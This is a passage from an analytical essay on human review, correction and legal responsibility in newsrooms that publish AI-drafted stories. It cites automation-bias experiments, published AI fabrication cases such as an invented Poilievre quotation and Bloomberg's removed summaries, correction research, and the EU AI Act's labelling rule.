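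In the same study, the hospital intercepted 137 of 160 prescriptions when doctors accepted a pharmacist's objection, but only 2 of 60 when they rejected it. This suggests that a second person's objection has little effect if the first person is free to ignore it, although the figures don't show which of the 60 prescriptions were harmful. The proposed rule therefore lets the second person refuse a release. That person should look at the evidence before reading the first person's reason.

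The power to stop items also needs a limit. Sorrentino and colleagues cite research in which vetoes by less knowledgeable people suppressed useful changes in large organisations. If any member of staff could stop a story permanently, a friend of the council leader could block a report that she had been charged with bribery. The owner must be able to lift the stop, and the log should show who imposed it.

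Suppose a warehouse in Harnby catches fire at 11.40 on a Tuesday night. The fire service posts a notice telling people in nearby streets to close their windows. An agent writes a story from the notice and several posts by residents, one of whom claims that the warehouse's owner ignored safety warnings. The verifier holds the draft because it finds no support for this claim.

The hold goes to the night editor, who owns public-safety stories. She phones the fire service, confirms the advice and removes the allegation. The verifier passes the new version, so she doesn't need an override. The story is out by midnight. The allegation becomes a separate item, which waits for a second person in the morning and for a reply from the warehouse's owner. At 12.30 an agent drafts an update saying that the fire is out, and the verifier passes it. A photographer at the scene can still see flames and uses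 her phone to stop the update. She doesn't have to write a better version or prove when the fire will end.

The rule works less well if the night editor is asleep and the deputy doesn't answer. The draft stays on hold, and a resident who relies on the site may leave the windows open. Publishing the whole draft after a timeout would also publish the allegation. It would be safer to approve fixed wording in advance, which the software can use to link to any official emergency notice without adding its own text. The public-safety owner would be responsible for that decision and for the list of accounts it covers. The software could still link to a false notice if somebody hacked the fire service's account, but residents would get the warning in most emergencies.

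Someone who runs an outlet alone still isn't entitled to release a story without examining the evidence for it, and has no colleague to notice if they do. Sole operators will object that the rule assumes a staff they don't have. Ryan Merket at RuntimeWire or Emilio Salmeri at Redazione Zero would be the owner, the deputy and the engineer, with nobody to ask for a second opinion. They could add that having one person make the decisions and answer for them avoids much of the confusion that troubled the Post. This objection is partly right.

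Such an outlet can follow most of the rule easily, since one person can write a reason, log a change of threshold and leave items on hold overnight. Providing a second reader is harder. If a tenth of the 170 drafts held in every 1,000 were sensitive and each needed 20 minutes, the second reader would have less than six hours of work in about seven weeks, assuming 20 drafts a day. Two small outlets could plausibly do this for each other, but they would have to trust each other with unpublished stories, and the partner might also be asleep when a draft needs review.

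An operator who can't find a partner could leave sensitive items on hold whenever the verifier flags them, or keep such subjects out of the pipeline, as Salmeri does. Either way, readers would miss some true and important stories.

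## What human reviewers catch before publication

The power to stop an item is of little use to an editor who notices nothing wrong with it. The log entry for an approved draft looks the same whether the editor compared every figure with its source or just read the headline and pressed a button. Careful checking removes errors, but without it an approval only records that a named person consented to publication.

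In the earlier example, a verifier passed 830 of 1,000 drafts, and 20 of those contained a material error. An editor who spends 20 minutes on each of the 830 will work for about 277 hours. If she finds 60 per cent of the errors, she removes 12, or one for every 23 hours of review. If she trusts the verifier and finds only 20 per cent, she removes 4, or one for every 69 hours, and approves 16 faulty stories. These catch rates are invented, and there appear to be no published ones from a working newsroom.

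### Why a verified draft gets less scrutiny

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission). When a draft has passed the automated fact-check, reviewers are mostly at risk of errors of omission.

A human reporter's weak draft often has a clumsy sentence or a missing name where the reporter was unsure, which gives the editor a useful clue about where to look. A language model can write as smoothly without evidence as with it, so the editor loses that clue.

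An accurate label can also mislead. Suppose the Harnby draft gives the tax rise as 4.9 per cent, with a green tick and the words "verified, one source" beside the figure. The verifier did compare the figure with the budget papers, but a busy editor can easily take the label to mean that the figure is correct, when it means only that the figure matches a document.

Some of this trust is reasonable. If 2.4 per cent of passed drafts are faulty, an editor who approves all of them unread will be right more than 97 times in 100. At 21 items a day, she will approve a faulty one about every other day and may not learn of it unless somebody complains, so light checking will seem to work. The remaining errors are also the ones the verifier could not find, and an editor who looks at the same budget papers won't find them either.

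Sorrentino and colleagues count automation bias among the ways editorial judgement moves to language models. They also cite research in which people continued to trust AI too much or too little despite measures to make it more transparent, so more information about the software may not solve the problem.

### Experiments with wrong AI answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School working paper, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how often people accept wrong answers from a chatbot. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They consider this broader than automation bias because the person stops reasoning about the question altogether.

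Across three studies, 1,372 participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

Participants with access to AI had a GPT-4o chatbot next to each puzzle. They could ignore it, question it or overrule it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

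In the first study, which had 359 participants, those with a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 79.8 per cent of its wrong answers and 92.7 per cent of its correct ones, so they had some ability to recognise bad advice.

The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answers alone. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. So wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, while correct advice raised it by 25.

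Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. An editor's sense of having checked a draft properly may be just as unreliable.

In the second study, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

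| Conditions | Wrong answers followed, when participants consulted the chatbot | Puzzles solved without a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 80% | 46% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 75% | 47% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 72% | 33% |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 80% | 42% |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 58% | 64% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles. In the second study alone, it did not make them follow wrong advice more often. But when Shaw and Nave combined all three studies, they found that time pressure made people more likely to accept a wrong answer than to overrule it and solve the puzzle. The size of this effect is very uncertain. More time may therefore help editors, but is unlikely to be enough, because participants with no time limit still followed three-quarters of the wrong answers.

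Reward and feedback worked better. Participants who received both rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others, and followed correct advice slightly more often. But they still solved fewer puzzles when the chatbot was wrong (45.5 per cent) than when they worked without it (64.2 per cent). The study can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because nobody received only one.

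Across the three studies, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to accept the chatbot's mistakes, while those who did well on a reasoning test or enjoyed thinking hard were less likely to.

When reviewers doubt a claim, the most useful thing they can do is often to admit that they don't know whether it is true, because that leads to a phone call or to holding the story. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit this, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

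Editors reviewing news might do better or worse than the people who solved puzzles in Shaw and Nave's studies. Editors can phone a source, often know the subject and have reputations to protect. But a decent verifier is right far more often than the chatbot in those studies, so editors have less reason to expect a mistake. They also review drafts for years, while Shaw and Nave observed each person on only seven puzzles. Shaw and Nave recommend field experiments and tests with other kinds of task.

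A web search found no comparable experiment with journalists or editors, though one may exist. A newsroom shouldn't treat 80 per cent as a forecast of how often its editors will approve faulty drafts. It also can't assume that people who are free to overrule a machine will do so when the machine is wrong.

### What newsrooms say about the work

The evidence from newsrooms is mostly managers' impressions. Scroll limited its staff's review of AI-assisted text after close checking had tired them. The Reuters Institute does not report what the limit was or how many errors occurred before and after the change, so the benefit is unknown.

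Fatigue from close checking could lead to cognitive surrender. A reviewer who has examined 15 sound drafts line by line has good reasons to examine the sixteenth less closely.

At YLE, Annika Ruoranen had to ask middle managers whose days were already full to handle AI governance as well. If a newsroom also asks such managers to review AI drafts without taking other work away, they will probably approve the drafts quickly.

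Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI strategy at Czech Television, told the institute how reviewers can skip an important step: "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets." She said it is then just as easy to go one step further and end up with a nearly finished piece. Ibrahim Shehu, editor-in-chief of the Media Trust Group in Nigeria, complained that many young people in his newsroom "are not thinking a lot" because they want to use AI to get things done quickly. Older editors have often said similar things about younger colleagues, so his remark is weaker evidence than a count of mistakes would be.

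How newsrooms judge their AI tools may discourage careful review. In a survey of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA, the most common measure of success was efficiency, with 42 per cent reporting time saved. An editor who spends 20 minutes checking a draft makes the tool look less successful by this measure, even if she finds a serious error.

### Three published failures

In April 2026, a New York Times article about the Canadian prime minister winning a majority falsely quoted Pierre Poilievre as calling members of his party who had joined the government "turncoats". According to a Times statement in Cyca (2026), *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool supplied links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like a transcript, and the quotation came from that text.

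The Times's policy requires editors to review any work that involves generative AI. It is not known what the editors checked in this case, or whether they knew the quotation came from an AI tool. The newspaper's correction, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces, mentions only the reporter, who "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned". The quotation also ran in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

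Cyca reports that a reader questioned the quotation the day after publication, after looking through Poilievre's speeches from March and not finding it. The check was tedious but required no special access, and the tool had given the reporter a link to a video to compare the words with.

Cleveland.com put Kaitlin Durbin's byline on a story she had nothing to do with, months after the site had described its review process in some detail. Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) reports that an "AI rewrite specialist" and the reporter who supplied the material both checked each AI draft. They had learned to check quotations closely, because the AI was most likely to get those wrong. Leila Atassi, the editor in charge, said in February that no errors had reached publication. According to The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper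 has a new star writer. It isn't human* (2026), the AI-drafted articles carried a note saying that staff had reviewed them.

According to the September correction, "a reporter's byline was added to the story in error", with no explanation of who or what had added it. Durbin said the story did not use her past reporting, so another reporter may have supplied the material and checked the text properly. Nobody has shown that the article itself was wrong. But either no one checked the byline, or someone checked it and missed the mistake. A reviewer who has learned to focus on quotations may pay little attention to a field that software usually fills in.

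In a cruder case, an April 2026 article on Space Daily, a site owned by Brown Brothers Media, opened with a chatbot's reply to its instructions: "Now I have all the verified sources I need." The technology site Futurism found the article in an investigation that Tobitt summarises. Brown Brothers Media told Futurism in September that human editors are responsible for reviewing and approving articles before publication.

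The April article does not prove this claim false, because the company says it changed its practices in May. It is unclear what review, if any, took place in April, but it is hard to believe that anyone read even the article's first sentence before publication. That sentence also shows that "verified" can mean very little when a language model applies it to its own work.

An editor can also read a story and miss invented quotations. In 2024 the Cody Enterprise, a Wyoming newspaper, published several in stories by a new reporter. He admitted using AI after another journalist looked into his work. The paper's editor, Chris Bacon, wrote that he had "failed to catch" the quotations and that catching them had been his job, according to Fortune (2024). An invented quotation is hard to spot by reading alone because it usually sounds like something the person might have said.

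Such cases show that review can fail, but not how often. Newsrooms seldom announce the errors their reviewers catch, so the public mostly learns about the ones they miss. Atassi acknowledged errors in the drafts but did not say how many.

The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by a fake author. Its editor learned from that column what to look for and pulled three more columns that showed similar signs before they were published, Press Gazette reports.

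Calculating a failure rate requires checking the sound items as well as the faulty ones. Something close to this happened with the newsletter of the journalist Peter Vandermeersch. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a reporter found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of its 53 posts, or 28 per cent. The figure covers one person's newsletter, so it is little evidence about newsrooms with editors. The case does show that experience is a poor substitute for checking. Vandermeersch wrote that even he, with all his years of experience, had fallen into the trap.

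### The hours that review would take

Review time depends on which drafts a newsroom wants a person to check. In the first 11 weeks, RuntimeWire's system wrote about 932 stories a day and published 21 of them, according to the founder's figures quoted by Ingram.

Assuming a modest twenty minutes per item, an editor would have two minutes for each of ten claims. That is enough time to open a source and find the passage, but not to wait for someone to return a call. At that pace, checking the published items takes 7 hours a day, or 49 hours a week, which is more than one full-time job.

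If all 932 are full drafts, checking them would take 311 hours a day. That would need 39 people working eight-hour shifts every day, or about 54 working five days a week. No small outlet could pay for this, and most of the money would go toward checking stories that will never be published.

An outlet still has a reason to review some rejected drafts, since the verifier may be blocking sound stories. Reviewing a random sample of 50 a week would take about 17 hours at the same pace. An editor could save time by first discarding the drafts that nobody would want to publish.

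An outlet is more likely to keep its volume and spend less time reviewing each item. An editor with two hours a day for 21 items has less than six minutes for each. Reading a 1,500-word article takes about that long, so she could read each one once but would have no time to open the sources. She might remove a leftover prompt, an insult or an obvious contradiction, but she would have little chance of catching a quotation like the one from Poilievre.

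### Ways to improve the review

Opening each source is the most direct remedy for an invented quotation. If the reporter or an editor had watched the video, they would probably have prevented the error at the Times. Software can make this easier by showing the relevant passage next to each claim. It could also block approval until the editor has opened every passage, but a click doesn't prove that anyone read it. Opening the source wouldn't help with the Harnby tax rise, because the budget papers do give the figure as 4.9 per cent. The editor also has to check whether a later or better source exists, so the passage should appear with its date.

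The system could hide the verifier's result until the editor has judged the most important claims herself. She would then treat the tax figure as an open question and might think to look for the minutes or the video. If she and the verifier disagreed, she would look again. In Shaw and Nave's second and third studies, participants who rarely or never used the chatbot did about as well as people without one, whether or not its answers were right. But those participants chose not to use it much, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of hiding the verdict.

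Hiding every verdict would waste a useful tool, since correct advice raised accuracy by 25 points in the first study. A compromise would be to hide the verdicts only on the three claims per item that would do the most harm if wrong. Checking these claims at two minutes each would take about two hours a day at RuntimeWire's volume. The other claims would get much less attention.

A newsroom can seed a few drafts with known mistakes and count how many its editors find. Airport security staff face similar tests, in which the screening machine displays a weapon that isn't in the bag. For an editor who reviews 21 items a day, one seeded draft a day would add 20 minutes of work and roughly triple the number of faulty drafts she sees. She would also learn immediately whether she had found the mistake, much like the participants in Shaw and Nave's third study.

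A seeded error could get published, so the software must block these drafts whatever the editor decides and stop staff from copying them into a newsletter or social media post. Editors should know that the newsroom runs such tests, and managers should use the results to improve the process. If managers use them to punish people, editors may hold anything that looks slightly odd. The errors also need to vary. If they are all wrong numbers, editors will become very good at checking numbers and may neglect everything else.

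A limit on volume like Scroll's should follow from the hours available for review. Four hours a day allows 12 items at 20 minutes each, so an outlet of RuntimeWire's size would have to drop 9 of its 21 stories or publish them without approval. The limit gives editors enough time to check, but the participants who had no time limit still followed most of the wrong advice, which suggests that editors won't necessarily use the time. A limit on volume therefore works best together with a required task, such as opening the sources.

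Kasper Lindskow, the head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, told the Reuters Institute that human review of a single AI output is different from human review of the whole output, "where you can see patterns". He recommends adding the wider review and thinks it will become more necessary as AI takes on a larger role. As an example, James Fletcher of the BBC said that nobody can tell from one translated text whether a system uses male pronouns too often, but 10,000 texts would show it.

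An editor who reads one Harnby story may see nothing odd about a reference to the budget papers. A list of the sources behind the last 40 council stories might show that 30 relied on papers from before the meeting, which would suggest a fault in retrieval. Such patterns usually become visible only after some of the errors have reached readers. Simple searches could also have found two of the three published failures. Searching for phrases that chatbots use when they respond to instructions would have found the opening of the Space Daily article, and comparing bylines with the staff holiday calendar would have flagged Durbin's. Neither search would have found the Poilievre quotation, which was a single plausible sentence in an ordinary article.

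A newsroom could test which of these measures works for its own editors. It could hide the verifier's verdicts on a random half of its drafts, show them on the rest, and seed the same kinds of error in both halves. It would need about 100 seeded errors in each half to distinguish a catch rate of 60 per cent from one of 40 per cent. At one seeded error a day, the trial would take more than six months, so several newsrooms might reasonably share it.

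## What correction after publication can repair

Some errors will reach readers no matter how an outlet reviews its drafts. An outlet that publishes items without reading them first expects more errors and relies on finding and correcting them quickly. Correction works well for a wrong library opening time but much less well for a false accusation.

### From a complaint to a correction

People who check a random sample of published items mostly learn how often the outlet is wrong. In the earlier example, a verifier passed 830 drafts, 20 of them faulty. A person who checks 83 of these at random will find two errors on average and leave 18 in place, unless the errors share a cause that somebody can search for.

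Reader complaints require little of the outlet and often come from people who know the subject, but they also depend on luck. Kaitlin Durbin noticed her byline on a Cleveland.com story she hadn't written and complained on X, but a small site may have no reader who knows that a figure is wrong.

A source can also report an error, for example when the Harnby press officer phones about the tax rate. Software can detect some errors by comparing published stories with newer documents. When the council posts its minutes ten days after the meeting, a program could find that the figure is 3.9 per cent in the minutes but 4.9 in the story.

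When a newsroom monitors for problems, the useful sign may come from outside. Tobitt reports that the Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of its fake columnist only when an invoice arrived in a different name.

After someone detects a possible error, someone else has to decide whether it is real and material. The American Press Institute advises newsrooms to make one person responsible for corrections and to settle in advance who writes them and who approves them. The outlet can take a doubtful item offline while that person checks. It then corrects an item that is otherwise sound and withdraws one whose central claim is false, preferably leaving a notice at the same web address so that people who follow an old link learn why the story is gone.

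A corrected draft should go through the verifier again, along with the evidence that revealed the error. Without that evidence, the verifier may hold the correction because it contradicts the old budget papers.

The outlet then notifies readers. The American Press Institute recommends that readers be able to understand both the initial error and the correct information. A note such as "An earlier version said council tax would rise by 4.9 per cent; the council voted for 3.9" includes both, while "This story has been updated" includes neither. Last, the outlet repairs the copies, which in a pipeline can take longer than all the other steps.

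### How many people see the error

A simple measure of exposure is readers per hour multiplied by the hours until correction. If 12 people an hour read the Harnby story with the wrong tax rate, and the site corrects it after 10 hours, about 120 people have seen the error.

Suppose a regional publisher sends a phone alert saying that a bridge has collapsed, when the council has only closed it for an inspection. If 30,000 people open the alert each hour and an editor corrects it after six minutes, about 3,000 people will have seen the error. That is 25 times as many as at the Harnby site, even though the editor was 100 times faster. To keep the number down to Harnby's 120, she would have had to correct the alert within about 14 seconds. A short check before publication is far more useful here than a fast correction, although a delay also does more harm when an alert is urgent.

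The measure is rough because readership changes. If nobody had noticed the Harnby error until the minutes appeared ten days later, the multiplication would give 2,880 readers, but interest in a council vote would have faded well before then. An outlet that records its traffic can add up the actual hourly figures instead. Exposure also counts all readers and errors equally. Three thousand people who take a needless detour may suffer less in total than one person whose employer reads a false accusation.

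### Copies the outlet can't edit

Suppose the Harnby story also went into a newsletter that 800 people opened before anyone noticed the mistake, bringing total exposure to 920. Correcting the web page after one hour instead of ten would have reduced the total only to 812, because the correction would not have changed the emails.

A pipeline can automatically turn one story into an email, a social media post, an audio clip and a translation within minutes. This is part of its appeal, but it also makes the story hard to recall. The outlet can replace the audio on its own site and translate the corrected text, but it has to send a second email to correct the first. News Co/Lab's *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019) pointed out that platforms differ in what they let publishers change, so newsrooms need several correction workflows. At the time, for example, Twitter did not let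 users edit posts.

The software should record each destination as it sends an item there. An outlet can also publish first in the places where it has most control. If the Harnby site publishes on its own pages in the evening and holds the newsletter until morning, staff can correct an error that a reader reports overnight before it reaches the 800 people who open the email.

Copies on other people's sites are harder to repair. Tobitt describes a supposed art therapist whom outlets including Forbes, Vice and Tom's Guide quoted more than 30 times in a few months. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, removed her profile after her details turned out to be false. That should stop journalists from finding her there, but each outlet still has to correct its own articles.

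Even a site with many volunteer editors can leave a large share of errors uncorrected. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) examined problematic citations of retracted scientific papers. Wikipedia's editors had removed 54.9 per cent of the citations and added a note about the retraction to another 12.2 per cent. The remaining 32.9 per cent, or 278 citations, were still uncorrected when the researchers collected their data.

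Other AI systems may also keep the old version. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) examined errors in European Union laws that the EU later corrected. Of the 2,082 errors the method could test, 1,989 were still in a public dataset of legal texts used to train language models. Gracia also asked five models 59 questions about serious errors of this kind, without giving them any documents. More than half of the answers matched neither version of the law. Of the 127 that matched one, 45 per cent gave the erroneous version.

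The more useful result for publishers came from showing the models both versions together. With no sign of which one applied, they chose the corrected text only 53 per cent of the time. When both versions were dated and the correction was labelled, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99 per cent of the time.

Gracia co-founded a company that makes knowledge tools, and an AI model made nearly all of the study's judgements. The study covers law, internet standards and science, and it could not trace the models' mistakes to the datasets. The study still gives outlets a reason to prefer a dated correction notice to a silent edit. If an AI system finds the old and new Harnby figures in different places, the notice would help it choose between them, provided it also retrieves the notice.

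### Whether corrections reach people and change their minds

News Co/Lab concluded that corrected stories never reach as many people as the originals, though it also found little research on journalistic corrections in the digital age. Poynter (2012) describes one case with traffic data, in which NBC New York wrongly tweeted that police had ordered its helicopter away from the Occupy Wall Street protests. The police soon contradicted the report and two NBC accounts posted corrections, but the new information reached fewer people than the mistake.

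Producing more corrections may not solve this problem. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) studied annotations that users of the Chinese platform Weibo add to misleading posts. After Weibo introduced payments, users wrote more annotations, but the number Weibo displayed did not clearly grow any faster, and each annotation attracted less engagement than expected.

People who do see a correction often accept it. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed with a false report from the Canadian broadcaster CBC that a Canadian had become an executioner for the Islamic State group. Participants then saw a second feed, which for some included the CBC's retraction, another user's tweet questioning the story, or both.

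| Second feed | Participants who thought the claim somewhat or very accurate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 63.3% |
| Another person's tweet questioning the story | 53.2% |
| The broadcaster's own retraction | 19.0% |

The CBC's retraction improved beliefs by 0.91 standard deviations, a large effect. The other person's tweet had a much smaller effect, perhaps because it only raised doubts, while the CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short. Surprisingly, seeing both messages improved beliefs less than seeing the retraction alone. An outlet shouldn't assume that critics on social media have already corrected its errors.

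Every participant in the retraction group was shown the retraction soon after the false report, but readers of a news site may never come back. If 1,000 people read a false story and react as these participants did, about 633 will believe it without a correction and 190 if all of them see one. If only a fifth see it, about 544 will still believe the story. Clearer wording would make little difference, because most of those 544 people never saw the correction. Sending the correction to everyone who received the original newsletter would help much more.

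Outlets also have a reason to keep corrections quiet. In the same experiment, the retraction lowered trust in the CBC, but only by 0.12 standard deviations. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports a similar trade-off in two experiments in Chile with 1,472 people in total. Fact-checks of political misinformation reduced false beliefs but also lowered trust in news, especially when they contradicted claims that suited the reader's politics. Neither experiment tested outlets admitting their own errors. Freitag and colleagues tested one story, from a broadcaster unfamiliar to most Americans, and did not measure whether the loss of trust lasted. An automated outlet that corrects several stories a week might lose more trust than the CBC did over one.

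An error can also keep influencing people who have read and understood the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and Johnson and Seifert gave an early demonstration in the 1990s. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment. Participants read that a waterworks has shut down because a company dumped toxic chemicals in the water. Later they read that no evidence incriminates the company. Many still agree that the company dumped the chemicals and should take responsibility.

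This is consistent with the CBC result, because a retraction can greatly reduce a belief without removing it, and people may go on drawing conclusions from a claim they have been told is false. The waterworks report also leaves readers without another explanation for the shutdown, so a correction may work better if it gives one. For example, "The council cut the rise at the meeting, after the budget papers had gone out" gives readers a reason to stop believing the old tax figure.

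The evidence is less consistent for judgements about people. According to *Did he or didn't he?*, some studies find that a retracted allegation still affects how people see the person, while others find that it does not. One possible explanation is that the effect lasts when the allegation fits what else people have heard. If so, a false bribery story would do more lasting harm to a Harnby council leader whom residents already thought too friendly with developers.

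### Bloomberg's AI summaries

Bloomberg publicly corrected automated text in early 2025. The company planned to start adding three AI-written bullet points to its journalists' new stories on 15 January, according to WatersTechnology's *Bloomberg debuts GenAI news summaries*. By 29 March, The Washington Times (2025) had used a Google search to find at least 20 stories from which Bloomberg had removed the summary after publication.

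One of these summaries wrongly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans. Bloomberg removed two others from articles on President Trump's tariffs. One gave no source for the date tariffs were due to start. The other contained an "inaccuracy" that Bloomberg did not specify, so readers who had relied on that summary couldn't tell which part was wrong.

Bloomberg said that 99 per cent of its summaries met its editorial standards, but the number of summaries does not appear to be public. According to InPublishing, the company says it produces more than 5,000 stories a day. If every story had carried a summary, there would have been about 365,000 summaries by 29 March, and a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 3,650 bad ones. Bloomberg may have summarised far fewer stories, or its journalists may have stopped most of the bad summaries before publication. The search could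 also have missed many removals. Twenty is therefore a minimum count and weak evidence of the error rate.

In the documented cases, Bloomberg corrected individual stories by taking down the summary and adding a note, but it kept the summary feature. Lambert (2025) reports in *Bloomberg Launches GenAI New Summaries* that the company's subject experts evaluate summaries to refine the model. This could prevent repeated mistakes, but Bloomberg seems not to have published error rates from before and after any such change.

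Removing a faulty summary is an unusually easy repair because the journalist's article remains, whereas an outlet where agents write everything may have no article left after withdrawing the faulty text. Even then, the summaries were meant to help busy clients decide what to read, so some may have seen the wrong bullet point and never opened the correct article.

### Which harms can be reversed

The best argument for review after publication is that one error can lead editors to many others that item-by-item approval would miss. An editor who traces Harnby's wrong tax rate to outdated budget papers can correct every council story that used such papers and change the retrieval step to look for the minutes.

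Correcting a large archive can still take months. Brown Brothers Media, the owner of Space Daily, told Futurism that in May 2026 it had begun removing or correcting articles published under invented bylines. In September it was still working through them.

How much a correction can repair also depends on what readers, or other people, have already done because of the error.

| Published item | What a correction can repair | What may remain |
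|---|---|---|
| Wrong library hours | Plans of anyone who sees the notice in time | A few wasted trips |
| Wrong tax rate, corrected before bills arrive | Most household budgets | Some confusion |
| False accusation against a named person | The public record and many readers' beliefs | Lost work, and suspicion among people who missed the correction |
| Name of a child in an abuse case | The outlet's own page | Everyone who read the name still knows it |
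| False alert about a listed company | The information available to later investors | Losses on trades already made |

Review after publication is a reasonable choice for the first two items because exposure is usually low, the harm is small and most readers can change their plans. Requiring an editor to spend 20 minutes on every change of library hours would take time from stories where her attention matters more.

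Even a prompt and prominent correction may not repair all the harm from a false accusation. An employer who withdrew a job offer because of the story may not renew it, and the accused person can't find everyone who heard the story from a friend. The outlet may also face legal consequences that a correction does not remove.

When a story names a child, the name may be accurate, leaving no false belief to correct. Deleting the page limits further exposure, but classmates who have seen the name can't unlearn it, and an apology that draws attention to the story could increase the harm. The only reliable protection is to keep the name out of the published story.

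An error in the company alert may cause damage within seconds. Suppose the alert wrongly reports that a regulator has closed the company's main factory, and a shareholder sells at 80p before the correction returns the price to 100p. The shareholder learns the truth but has still lost 20p a share. Trading software that reads the alert may sell before anyone has time to notice the mistake.

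## Who answers for an item that no one reviewed

When a correction can't repair the harm from a false story, the injured person will want someone to answer for it. Suppose that at two in the morning an agent at the Harnby news site finds a court listing for a woman accused of fraud who shares a name with the council leader. The agent writes that the leader faces trial, the verifier finds the name in the listing and passes the draft, and the site publishes it. By breakfast, four hundred people have read the story, but no one who works for the site has.

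Whoever is legally liable may have to pay damages or withdraw the story, and whoever is professionally responsible has to explain it to readers, colleagues or a press council. The council leader could know who both are and still not know who had the power to prevent the error. The company that owns the site might be liable and its editor might have to explain the story, while only an engineer could have made the verifier compare dates of birth. At a one-person outlet, the same person fills all three roles but may still have done nothing that could have stopped this story.

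### The European rule on AI-generated text

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has treated AI-generated news differently depending on whether a person reviewed it. The rule is in Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act (official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*). It applies to "deployers", people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. They must disclose that AI generated or manipulated any such text they publish to inform the public "on matters of public interest".

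Apart from an exception for law enforcement, the deployer is exempt from this labelling duty only if the text has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A publisher who accepts responsibility for an unread story meets only the second condition and still has to label the story.

The European Commission explained how it interprets these terms in its July 2026 *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, local news can be a matter of public interest. They give the example of an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, so the Harnby budget story would count if the town were in the EU. The duty falls on the outlet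 and not separately on its journalists or freelancers. It can also apply to an outlet outside the EU that foresees readers there, so an American site such as RuntimeWire may have to comply.

The guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance, including the facts, by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, has real authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A grammar check, an automated review, a cursory approval or the mere existence of an editorial policy is not enough.

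An outlet also loses the exception if AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off. A pipeline could easily do this by accident, for example if an agent turns the approved Harnby story into a newsletter summary that nobody reviews.

Publishers got no extra time to prepare. The only grace period, which ran until 2 December 2026, was for companies that had to start adding machine-readable marks to the output of their existing AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a site with a turnover of €100,000 would pay at most €3,000.

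A voluntary code of practice published in June 2026 offers outlets a way to show that they comply. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Media companies that already follow editorial standards and answer to a regulator or press council can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a pre-publication review policy that names the responsible person and describes the staff and procedures involved.

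The code does not require outlets to document each review. This saves small outlets a lot of paperwork, but an inspector checking whether anyone read a particular story may find only a policy, which does not satisfy the Act on its own.

One passage of the code is also looser than the law. It describes text that needs a label as having neither human review nor a responsible publisher. Taken literally, this would let an outlet with a responsible publisher publish unreviewed text without a label. The Act requires both review and a responsible publisher before the label can be omitted, and the code does not replace the Act, so an outlet would be unwise to rely on that wording.

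### Reading, clicking and writing the rules

Suppose three outlets in an EU country each want to publish an AI draft of the Harnby budget story without a label. At the first, an editor reads the budget papers, watches the video of the meeting and corrects the tax rate before she approves the draft. If the outlet has a responsible publisher whose contact details readers can easily find, the exception should apply. It would probably apply even if she had missed the amendment in the video, because the test is whether she examined the substance, not whether she found every error.

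At the second outlet, an editor sees the verifier's green tick and clicks "approve" four seconds after opening the draft. Under the guidelines, this would count as cursory approval, so the story needs a label. But a regulator would struggle to tell it from the first editor's approval unless the system had recorded how long the draft was open or the editor admitted that she had not read it.

Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television, an intellectual property lawyer by training, took part in the working groups that helped develop the code. According to the Reuters Institute, she is sceptical about how the exception will work in practice, because an editor with an almost finished draft can easily skip opening its sources. The incentives support her doubt. An outlet that thinks a label will put readers off can avoid one by paying for real review or, much more cheaply, by asking somebody to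 click.

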